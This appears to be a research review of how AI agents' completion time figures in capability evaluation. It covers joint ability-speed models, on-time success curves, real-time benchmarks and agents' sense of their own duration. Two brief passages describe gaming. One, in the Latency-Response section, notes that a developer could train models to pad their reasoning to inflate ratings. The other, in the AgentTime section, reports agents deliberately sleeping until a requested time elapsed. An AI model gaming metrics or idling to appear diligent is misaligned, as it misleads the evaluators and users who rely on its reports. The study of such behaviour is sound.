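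The check matters because a violation can make the results look more certain than they are. If failing makes an agent's runs longer, its low speed partly reflects its failures. A model that treats low speed as separate evidence about ability counts the same failures twice.

*Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) attributes the problem to hierarchical models not describing how a response comes about. They join an equation for accuracy to an equation for time, so any remaining association between the two needs another term. Diffusion models instead describe a process in which evidence drifts randomly until it reaches the threshold for one answer or another. Which threshold it reaches determines the answer, and when it gets there determines the time. This is a natural way to model a quick choice between two options, but it is much less obvious what would be drifting while an agent spends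 an hour editing files and running tests.

### Latency-Response Theory

The most direct application of van der Linden's model to AI replaces the time with the length of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes before its final answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, first presented this approach in December 2025 and have since revised the paper. They give three equations for language model i and question j:

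$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i+b_j)$$

$$\ln T_{ij} \sim N(\omega_j-\varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

$$(\theta_i,\tau_i) \sim N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

T is now the number of tokens in the chain of thought. The symbol b also changes meaning, so that a smaller b makes a question harder, and the question's difficulty on the ability scale is −b/a. The model has no guessing parameter. Time intensity is written ω, and λ is the residual variance of log T. The new parameter φ lets the effect of speed vary between questions, whereas in van der Linden's equation a unit of speed has the same effect on every question.

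Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open-source models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They ran the models both with and without a worked example in the prompt, and capped the reasoning at 10,240 tokens. After removing models that got nothing right, they had 138 entries, apparently because they counted a model with each kind of prompt separately.

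They fit the model using stochastic approximation expectation-maximisation. Each round draws plausible values of θ and τ for every language model, given the current estimates of the question parameters. It blends these draws into a running average, then chooses the question parameters and ρ that best fit the average. Later rounds carry less weight, so the estimates settle. With the question parameters fixed, the researchers then find the most probable θ and τ for each language model. Van der Linden's framework came without a proof that the data can determine all the parameters uniquely. The researchers provide one that holds under mild conditions, chiefly that at least three questions separate language models by ability and at least three separate them by speed.

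The estimated ρ was strongly negative in all four data sets, meaning that more capable models wrote longer chains, and the relationship was strongest on the hardest questions. By the argument above, length should then help estimate ability, and the researchers compared their method with plain IRT to measure how much it did.

To test prediction, they pooled the 100 questions from AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. They estimated the question parameters from 100 entries and kept 28 others for testing. For each test entry, they estimated ability from 80 of the questions and predicted the answers to the remaining 20, repeating this until they had predicted every question. The average error was 0.183 with chain length and 0.269 without, a reduction of about a third. The joint model had the lower error in all five rounds, by margins of 0.013 to 0.156.

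This is the best evidence for the approach, because it concerns answers that the model had not seen. However, the measure of error is a poor choice because it rewards overconfidence. It is the average distance between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a language model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, an accurate prediction of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a prediction of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Some of the gain could therefore come from overconfidence rather than better predictions. A measure that penalises overconfidence, such as the logarithmic score, would show whether it does.

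To test consistency, Xu and colleagues split MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions and estimated every entry's ability on each set. The variance of an entry's five estimates, summed over all 138 entries, was 2.01 for the joint model, 14% lower than the 2.34 for plain IRT. More consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A model that tends to write at length will do so on all five sets, so mixing a stable habit like this into the rating would make the rating more consistent.

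They also simulated an adaptive test, which starts with the same ten questions for every model and then repeatedly picks the remaining question that is most informative about the model being tested. At most test lengths, the joint estimate was closer than the plain IRT estimate to the ability estimated from all the questions. The paper plots this as curves but doesn't report how many questions were saved. The comparison also treats the methods' own full-length estimates as the truth, so it measures how quickly an estimate settles, not whether it is correct.

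The joint model can also work with fewer language models. With 50, plain IRT produced unusable question parameters, with an error of 28.8 for discrimination compared with 3.9 for the joint model. Plain IRT was slightly better with 75, and the joint model was slightly better with 100 or 125. The large gain is therefore limited to the smallest sample, where a question that nearly every language model fails can make the IRT estimates diverge towards infinity.

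Some rankings changed as well. On AIME25, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B solved 15 questions with an average of 5,168 tokens, and the "instruct" version solved 14 with 5,922. Plain IRT ranks the thinking version higher, while the joint model ranks the instruct version higher because of its longer reasoning. Models with longer chains generally rank higher under the joint model, but length isn't the only factor. A third model, Qwen3-32B, also solved 14 questions, using 8,333 tokens, and stayed below both. A buyer would be surprised to see a model move up for solving one fewer question and using more tokens. If such rankings mattered commercially, a developer could also try to raise a model's rating by training it to pad its reasoning.

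Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which may violate the assumption that one correlation holds for all models. They suggest letting the distribution of lengths differ between right and wrong answers. The 10,240-token limit is another difficulty. Qwen3-32B's average of 8,333 tokens is so close to it that many of its chains were probably cut off, and the log-normal equation does not distinguish these from chains that ended there naturally.

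### Few models and many questions

In human testing, many people answer a limited set of items, while in AI benchmarking, relatively few models answer many items. For example, Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, fitted its BenchMIRT model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects IRT. It also considers the spread of ability among AI models, which may be skewed or clustered instead of following the bell curve that standard methods assume.

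They took realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of right and wrong answers. Because they had chosen the true values, they could check how well each method recovered them. They covered 18,000 conditions, with three kinds of IRT model and four estimation tools. Two of the tools are classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo (the family that includes van der Linden's Gibbs sampler). The other two are variational inference, which is a faster approximation, and a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses to estimate four parameters per question.

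The classical tools could be too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable question parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators have enough models for the intended use and run diagnostic checks before trusting the results, rather than abandon IRT.

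Jiang and colleagues simulated only right and wrong answers, so their findings don't directly test joint models. But a joint model has more to estimate. Latency-Response Theory needs five parameters per question, compared with two for its plain IRT counterpart, which comes to 2,500 against 1,000 for MATH500. It also assumes that both speed and ability are normally distributed. The results with 50 entries suggest that lengths can make up for a shortage of models to some extent. However, Xu and colleagues treated the estimates from their full set of models as the true values, whereas Jiang and colleagues knew the true values.

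Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of models either. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking the same model again may reduce the noise in its results but doesn't create another independent test taker. One model with two prompts, or several models from one family, are also not fully independent test takers. Xu and colleagues treat their entries as independent, and propose a shared starting distribution for each family as a future improvement.

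The shortage is worse for agents, and it affects ρ most, because each test taker contributes only one pair of θ and τ. Suppose an evaluator has 14 agents, the number in METR's comparison of its method with IRT, and finds a correlation of −0.5 between ability and speed. Even if the abilities and speeds were known exactly and the agents were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.81 to 0.04. Knowing an agent's speed would remove about two-thirds of the initial uncertainty about its ability if the true correlation were −0.81, but almost none if it were 0.04.

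Takayama and Shimizu use a different source of extra evidence, the probability that a model gives to the correct option on a multiple-choice question. Some systems reveal this probability, and a value of 0.9 is more informative than a mark of "correct". In their simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. An agent that repairs a codebase over several hundred steps provides no comparable probability, which strengthens the case for using its completion time.

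Nguyen and Fithian ease the shortage by using information about the tasks. Their IRT model of METR's data predicts each task's difficulty from its human completion time and task family, rather than estimating it from agents' results alone. It also gives less weight to agents' repeated runs on a task, because those runs largely repeat the same information. Both ideas would work in a joint model, which could likewise predict a task's time intensity from human completion time.

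### Joint models and agents' clock times

Nobody appears to have published a joint model fitted to the clock times of multi-step agents. Jo and Wilson only propose van der Linden's model as one possible theory of capability for AI evaluation. Xu and colleagues fitted their joint model to single mathematics questions and used token counts, which may not be a good proxy for time. Nguyen and Fithian modelled real agents but left out completion times.

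A first attempt would have to change van der Linden's time equation. For a run with a censored time, the model should use the probability that the time exceeded the limit. It would also need to allow passes and failures on the same task to have different times, and to separate the time the agent spends working from time spent on queues and retries. The most convincing test would be to predict results on new tasks with and without the times, and compare the predictions using a score that penalises overconfidence. METR has many of the runs such a study would need, but it doesn't publish exact agent times, so outsiders can't yet try this on its data.

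## The view that only success within a time limit counts

A company whose website is down wants to know whether an agent will find the fault before customers start leaving. An ability θ and a speed τ don't answer that until someone combines them. On a third view, speed matters only through what it lets an agent finish in time. Evaluators should then report on-time success, the probability that the agent delivers a correct result by a deadline d:

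$$F(d) = P(\text{correct and } T \le d)$$

T is the agent's own clock time on the run. Plotting F(d) for every deadline d gives a curve that starts at zero and rises until it levels off at the ordinary success rate. METR's success rates approximate this final level because METR gives agents generous token budgets.

Drawing the curve requires no theory of ability or speed. If an agent makes 100 runs and 45 are correct and finished within 30 minutes, the estimate of F(30) is 45%. Any evaluator who records each run's time and result can do this count, as long as the time limit on each run is longer than the longest deadline on the chart.

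### Two agents and several deadlines

Suppose agent A gives a correct result on 90% of its runs and takes a median of 40 minutes, while agent B is right on 70% and takes a median of 10. Suppose also that their times are log-normal with σ = 0.8, and that right and wrong runs take equally long. On-time success is then the success rate, p, multiplied by the share of runs that finish in time:

$$F(d) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln d-\ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

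Here m is the median time. For A and a 15-minute deadline, ln(15/40) is −0.98, and dividing by 0.8 gives −1.23. Φ(−1.23) is about 0.11, so 11% of A's runs finish in time. Of those, 90% are correct, so F(15) is about 0.10.

| Deadline | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 30 minutes | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 60 minutes | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 120 minutes | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 |

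The curves cross at about 73 minutes, so which agent is better depends on the deadline. A user whose jobs are half emergencies with a 15-minute deadline and half repairs with a two-hour deadline can average the two rows, which gives 0.46 for A and 0.59 for B. The six-minute and two-hour agents from the beginning of the report are easier to compare because their overall success rates are equal. If their times are equally spread out, the fast agent has the higher success rate within the deadline until the slow one catches up at the longest deadlines.

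One can also compare the time each agent takes to reach a given success rate. B reaches 50% after about 16 minutes and A after 45. A reaches 80% after 106 minutes, and B never does. This comparison can make the gap between two agents look much larger or smaller than comparing success rates does.

Spending more money can also change the ranking. Two copies of B working in parallel would produce at least one correct result within two hours about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for A. This assumes that the copies fail independently and that someone can recognise the correct result. The first assumption is doubtful because there are many tasks that an agent either always passes or always fails.

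### People and agents on the same clock

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine learning research problems and compared their scores after equal amounts of clock time. It therefore puts human time and agent time on the same axis, unlike METR's time horizon. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from additional time. The two-hour results alone would have led readers to the wrong conclusion about a week-long project.

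Those results are now out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites work that METR published in July 2026 as evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks.

TasteVal gives each participant 40 hours of experiments on one H100, a chip used to train AI models, within 120 hours of clock time. The 40 hours count down only while the chip is busy, so time spent thinking between experiments counts only toward the 120-hour limit. The model under test designs experiments and interprets their results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and ran 20 models six times on each task. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt at each task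 as the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn mainly compare the chip time needed to reach a given score. If the expert used the full 40-hour budget to reach a score that a model reached after 20 hours, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much of the budget each model needed. These have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

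Both trends come from the same runs, yet one is nearly five times as fast as the other. This may be partly because scores usually rise more slowly as a project goes on, so a model that finishes slightly above the expert could have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. A forecast based on TasteVal therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster cares about reaching today's results sooner or getting better results in the same time.

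Newer models seem to use long budgets better than the agents of 2024 did. In TasteVal, 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still improved their test score after 30 hours on the chip, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5. However, these tasks give a quick and reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. A multiplier of 2.3 also doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 finishes first in elapsed time, because a model can do well by thinking for a long time before each experiment.

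Rankings can still change over runs that last days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tracks the best result of each of 18 models over time in a contest to improve the training of a small language model. Lower numbers are better. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had reached 3,100 and Kimi K3, in a scaffold called prime-agent, had reached 3,125. By the end of their runs, which the company lists as about three and a half days each, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had reached 3,058 and Kimi K3 had reached 2,930. A one-day deadline would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol Pro ahead of Kimi K3.

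### Tests in which the world keeps moving

In most benchmarks, nothing changes until the agent acts. For example, a broken program stays the same while the agent thinks about how to fix it, so the evaluator has to impose a deadline. In several recent tests, events continue while the agent is thinking, so the deadline is part of the task itself.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. One group of its 1,120 scenarios tests timing. An agent might have to message colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, wait three minutes, and order one itself if nobody replies. The simulation pauses while the model generates each response, then moves its clock forward by the time the model took to generate it, so an outage or a refused request doesn't make the agent late.

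GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but passed none of the scenarios that test timing. More reasoning lowered its pass rate on those scenarios, from 5.2% at minimal effort to 2.3% at low and 0.0% at high. On scenarios that require a long series of actions, more reasoning raised its pass rate from 32% to 53% to 69%. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1% of the timing scenarios.

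Froger and colleagues then ran the timing scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which generating a response takes no simulated time. GPT-5's score rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%, which put GPT-5 ahead. The difference between the modes measures how much of each model's failure came from slowness. Both models still failed most of the scenarios in instant mode, perhaps partly because some require simultaneous actions and the scaffold allowed only one at a time.

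The models in Gaia2 date from 2025, but newer ones face the same problem when events move faster. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models read a text description of the game and choose among legal moves. The game runs in real time and continues under the last command until a new one arrives. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model needed 824 to answer. The model chose a left turn that would have been safe, but the snake had moved by the time the command arrived, and the turn killed it.

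Pan and colleagues mainly compare GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a small, fast model that scores the available options instead of writing an answer and took about half a second. The scores measure progress towards a target, from 0 to 100. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol averaged about 44 and Jev about 28. When the games kept running at normal speed, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev 13.5. At one and a half times and twice the normal speed, Jev's average fell to about 10.9 and 6.6. These four conditions are like points on an on-time success curve, with the paused games corresponding to an unlimited deadline.

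Responding quickly isn't enough to score well in these games. The model with the best live score, 16.6, took 0.82 seconds per response, while a much smaller model that took 0.25 seconds scored 7.4. Pan and colleagues found a way to use the slow model's reasoning without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's live score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2. An agent's score under a deadline can therefore depend a good deal on reasoning done before the clock started.

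How fast the surroundings respond also matters, since an agent spends part of its time waiting for tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of a run as the sum over its N steps:

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}+t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right)$$

The first term is the time the model takes to generate its output at step i, and the second is the time the tool takes to respond. Suppose a small model needs one second per step and a large one needs four. If tools respond instantly, the small model completes 100 steps in 100 seconds and the large one completes 25. If every tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model completes 19 steps in 1,000 seconds and the large one completes 18, so the small model loses nearly all of its advantage.

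Ma and colleagues tested this on four text adventure games with six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all on the same hardware. They added an artificial delay of zero or about 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action. In *Detective*, with no delay and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With 50-second delays, the largest model won all four games. The three smallest models were too weak for their speed to help at any delay. The same models with the same deadline can therefore rank differently by on-time success if a test suite takes a minute to run instead of a second.

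The researchers also gave models mathematics and science questions with a time limit set at 75% of the time they had needed without one. Few models adapted well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B finished 48% of its answers in time and got 42% right and on time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 75% and 74%. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with no reward for late answers finished 56% in time and got 52% right and on time. On the harder AIME problems, which need more thought, the same training raised the share finished in time from 30% to 53%, but the share that were also right rose only from 27% to 33%.

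### When the late answers are the good ones

The example of agents A and B assumed that right and wrong runs take equally long. If they don't, multiplying the success rate by the share of runs that finish in time gives the wrong rate of success within the limit. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) reports measurements of how large this error can be.

The researchers simulated an automated laboratory in which a model reads a few noisy measurements and decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample. The value of an answer is therefore how much it improves on rejection, which the researchers could calculate exactly because they built the simulation. They compared Claude Haiku 5.5 answering directly ("fast mode") with the same model reasoning first. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, and accepting a bad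 one lost 1. These are single decisions with real deadlines of 2.1 to 60 seconds, much simpler than an agent's work when it edits files for an hour.

In the central experiment, both modes answered 1,200 new decisions. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the reasoning mode's answers arrived in time. These gained 0.051 on average over rejecting the sample, while the late ones gained 0.251, about five times as much. The model controls how much it reasons in this mode, and nearly all of the on-time answers had used no reasoning, so the deadline had excluded the cases where reasoning helped.

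When every answer is valid, as here, multiplying the averages overstates the delivered value by

$$t(1-t)(v_{\text{late}}-v_{\text{on}})$$

where t is the share of answers that arrive in time and the two v's are the average gains of late and on-time answers. With these numbers the error is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The product predicted a gain of 0.073 per decision, and reasoning delivered 0.023. Some of the error arises because harder decisions both take longer and offer more to gain. But when Barazandeh and colleagues made the prediction separately within groups of similar decisions, it was still 0.047, about twice the delivered value.

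A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate, but not that fast mode was better at this deadline. The evidence is therefore stronger for the warning about multiplying averages than for the ranking of the two modes.

The same formula shows how much the assumption matters for agent A. With a 40-minute deadline, half its runs finish in time, and the product gives 0.45. If its quick runs are right 84% of the time and its slow ones 96%, the true figure is 0.42. If it tends to get stuck when it fails, so that quick runs are right 98% of the time and slow ones 82%, the true figure is 0.49. Wrong answers took longer than right ones on the Iranian doctoral exams, so the product would be too low there. Counting the runs that are both correct and on time avoids the problem, which is a good reason to publish the time of each run instead of an average.

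Barazandeh and colleagues also compared four Claude models on 480 decisions, with results much like the example of A and B. Within 2.1 seconds, Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode delivered the most value, 0.284 per decision. Opus 5.5 delivered only 0.047 in that time, although its answers were worth 0.454 if the laboratory waited for all of them. From 4 seconds on, the best choice was Opus with accelerated output, which costs twice as much per token.

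### Arbitrary deadlines and borrowed speed

An evaluator who gives A and B a 60-minute deadline will report that B is better, while one who gives them 90 minutes will report that A is better. Neither deadline is more natural than the other, and a developer who could choose the deadline could also choose the winner. On-time success also depends on how fast the model is served. Opus with accelerated output is the same model as standard Opus, served faster to customers who pay extra. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on a single chip from 8 to 56, the share of its reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79% to 1.4%, although the model was just as capable as before.

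The result also depends on when timing starts. In another experiment, the researchers started timing when the measurement became available instead of when they sent the request. Preparing and queuing the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so nearly every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline in both modes.

Publishing the whole curve addresses most of the complaint about arbitrary deadlines, since readers can look up the success rate at their own deadline. When curves cross, as A's and B's do, the ranking depends on the deadline, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to specify the mix of deadlines it is for. The same kind of curve works for other budgets. Froger and colleagues, for example, plot how many Gaia2 scenarios each model solves for less than a given amount of money.

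A simulated clock partly answers the complaint about serving speed. It can exclude outages, as Gaia2's does. Running the same tasks with and without thinking time counted on the clock also separates poor decisions from slow ones. But Gaia2's clock still includes the time a provider takes to generate text, so faster servers would still raise the scores. An evaluator could instead count a fixed amount of simulated time per token. Pan and colleagues list one earlier game benchmark, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, that can run on such a clock. This makes results easier to reproduce on different servers, but it ignores the fact that large models usually take longer per token, and it needs a separate rule for time spent waiting for tools. Ma and colleagues' limits on the mathematics and science questions have a similar drawback. Because they are set as multiples of each model's own normal time, they remove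 the advantage of a fast model along with the effect of slow hardware.

What the result should include depends on the purpose of the measurement. The company with the broken website is buying the model, the scaffold and the servers together, so it should want a result that includes all three, measured under its usual load. A researcher tracking model abilities over several years has good reason to exclude the servers.

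A curve drawn from runs with no stated deadline has another weakness, because an agent may work differently when it knows about a deadline. The evidence is mixed. When Barazandeh and colleagues put the actual deadline in the prompt for two of their model configurations, delivered value changed by an estimated 0.02 at most. The Qwen models in *Timely Machine* hardly changed the length of their reasoning when their budgets grew, whereas GPT-5.1 shortened its reasoning so much under time limits that its accuracy fell. To measure how an agent performs when it knows the deadline, evaluators have to run it again with each deadline they care about stated in the prompt.

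## Whether an agent's completion time is a property of the agent

Joint estimation and on-time success both depend on the agent's clock time, which METR does not publish because it varies so much between providers and set-ups. Engineers who study computing systems for agents have measured what takes up this time. Their results largely support METR's concern, but also show that part of the time depends on the agent itself.

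### Where the minutes go

If an agent takes one step after another, the clock time of a run with K steps is

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(q_k+\frac{n_k}{r_k}+w_k\right)$$

At step k, q is the delay before the model starts writing, n is the number of tokens it writes, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is the wait for a tool.

The number of tokens depends mostly on the model and its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons. The number of steps depends on the model, the scaffold and the task. The provider has the most control over r and q, although large models also tend to generate tokens more slowly on the same hardware. *JS²* (2026) reports that most of the delay on a busy service comes from queuing rather than generating tokens. Tool delay depends on the network, the evaluator's machines and the commands the agent runs. The time spent waiting for an experiment depends mainly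 on the task, though the agent chooses which experiments to run.

Some scaffolds also split the work between sub-agents. Three sub-agents working in parallel for ten minutes use 30 agent-minutes but only ten minutes of clock time, so an evaluator has to say which figure it is reporting.

The model's share of an agent's run time varies widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of run time to the model. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and other software took about as much time as the model or more. Experiments took up 90% of a research agent's time.

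For agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, findings differ on whether the model or the desktop takes more time. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), planning and reflection by the model took 76–96% of one agent's time. Chang and colleagues tested another agent on tasks from the same benchmark, OSWorld, and found that the simulated desktop took over 70%. But when they set the server to process four requests at once instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model became the main source of delay.

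### One transcript, two completion times

Suppose an agent writes 80,000 tokens during a run and waits 40 seconds for tools. At 7 milliseconds per token, the writing takes 560 seconds and the whole run takes ten minutes. At 30 milliseconds per token, the writing takes 2,400 seconds and the run takes just over 40 minutes. The two transcripts are identical, but only the first run meets a 30-minute deadline, and in van der Linden's model the two would differ in speed by about ln 4, or 1.4.

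A faster server shortens only the writing, so an evaluator can't correct for the difference in speed by dividing every time on the slow service by four, and a single τ can't describe the effect. If the transcript also includes an hour-long training job, the run takes 70 minutes on the fast service and about 101 on the slow one, which is less than one and a half times as long.

Differences of this size also appear between agents with similar scores. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), four configurations that each solved about 64% of tasks differed 3.9-fold in mean clock time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 at maximum effort matched GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long. A slow server is unlikely to be the main reason, because Kimi K3 also generated about 6.5 times as many tokens per task.

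### Clock time, tokens, steps and money

| Measure | Unaffected by | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Prices, and how a model divides text into tokens | Whether the model, the server or a tool caused a delay |
| Tokens | Server speed and tool delay | The time each token takes, and all waiting |
| Steps | Server speed and the length of each response | How much the agent does in a step |
| Money | Server speed, unless the customer pays for speed or rents by the hour | Delays that nobody bills for |

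Token counts and completion times can rank agents' speed differently. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld at low and medium effort. Medium effort cut the average time per task from 492 to 268 seconds and the number of model calls from 56 to about 33, even though it raised the number of tokens from 1,598 to 4,125. An evaluator who counted tokens would therefore have ranked low effort as faster. At low effort, the model wasted steps by repeating actions that didn't work. Medium effort also raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6%.

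Step counts can also mislead. On the same tasks at low effort, Claude Opus 5 took about 14 steps and 86 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra took about six steps and 90 seconds.

Money puts tokens, tools and rented machines into one unit, but the bill depends on much more than the amount of work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering what was missing. Chang and colleagues estimate that rented machines account for over 99% of a research agent's costs, which leaves less than 1% for tokens. In the 35,037 real coding sessions they examined, the provider kept the processed conversation in memory for only five minutes, and reprocessing it after it expired accounted for 31.5% of the total cost. The price of a session therefore depended partly on how quickly the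 user replied.

Latency-Response Theory uses the length of the chain of thought in place of time. This is reasonable for a single mathematics question answered without tools on a server that runs at a steady speed, because the time is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. Changing the server then adds the same amount to the logarithm of every time.

Once an agent uses tools, its token count no longer reliably predicts its completion time. When Chang and colleagues gave the report-writing stage of a research agent to a slower model, the total number of tokens fell, but the run time rose from 10.0 to 12.7 hours. Tool waits also vary too much to treat as a fixed delay per step. On a web-browsing benchmark, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. Chain-of-thought length reflects how much a model deliberates, but doesn't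 include these waits.

### Whether agents know how long they take

People sitting an exam can decide to hurry or to check their work. We need evidence that an agent can estimate and control how long it takes before we interpret its completion time as the same kind of choice.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) tested the first of these with 68 short tasks and four models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to building a tool for searching text patterns. In the first of four experiments, each model estimated how long a task would take it before starting. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. For the two smaller models, the medians were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

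In the second experiment, the models had to say which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 difficult pairs, they were right 46–58% of the time. GPT-5 got only two of 11 pairs right when the task labelled harder was quicker. But Garikaparthi had selected these pairs to defeat the rule that harder tasks take longer, and on randomly chosen pairs the models were almost always right. The result shows that GPT-5 relies on this rule, but it doesn't show that the model has no ability to judge how long tasks take.

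In the third experiment, the models estimated their time after finishing. On average, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took it eight seconds. The fourth experiment used six multi-step tasks with tools. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds but had predicted it would take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o ran for about ten minutes on four of them and afterwards estimated that it had taken roughly half a minute or less.

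Garikaparthi attributes these failures to missing information. The prompt doesn't specify the model's hardware, and the same 200 tokens might take four seconds on one machine and twenty on another. Agents with access to a clock have a better chance of avoiding these failures, and in October Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three newer ones in *AgentTime*: Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. They gave the agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the benchmarks' time limits, and asked each agent to work on each task for three different durations, in separate runs. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

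| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in run time when the request grew 16-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable usually overran short requests and stopped early on long ones, but it used much more of the extra time on open-ended work, such as optimising a program. To test whether the scaffold was responsible, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped Claude Code and Codex on 34 tasks. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained, which suggests that control over run time depends mainly on the model, even though run time itself depends heavily on the provider.

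Agents sometimes used up the requested time without working. Near the end of 49 on-time runs on agent tasks, Astra was still making progress in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and deliberately sleeping until the time was up in 14. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

The researchers also asked the agents to forecast how long they would take when no completion time was requested. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median actual times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts still rose roughly in proportion to actual times, so the agents could tell to some extent which tasks would take longer. After a run, they could estimate its length well from timestamps in the transcript. When the researchers removed the timestamps, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a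 factor of 5.4.

Fable mostly works until it considers the task finished, whatever time the user requests, so a long run is weak evidence that it chose to be careful. Astra has much more control over its completion time, but its speed is hard to estimate for a different reason: a single sentence in the prompt can make it take twelve times as long. τ would therefore mostly describe a habit in Fable's case and partly describe the instructions in Astra's. An evaluator cannot assume that either agent used additional time to do better work.

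### Making agent times comparable

*cua-speedrun* comes closest to showing how agent time should be reported. Aggarwal and colleagues run every agent on identical virtual machines and report each agent's effort setting. They start the clock when the agent receives its instructions, and separate the desktop's time from the agent's. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task over five repeats of a 50-task set, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds between repeats. Under fixed conditions, mean completion time can be a stable property of the model, scaffold and servers together.

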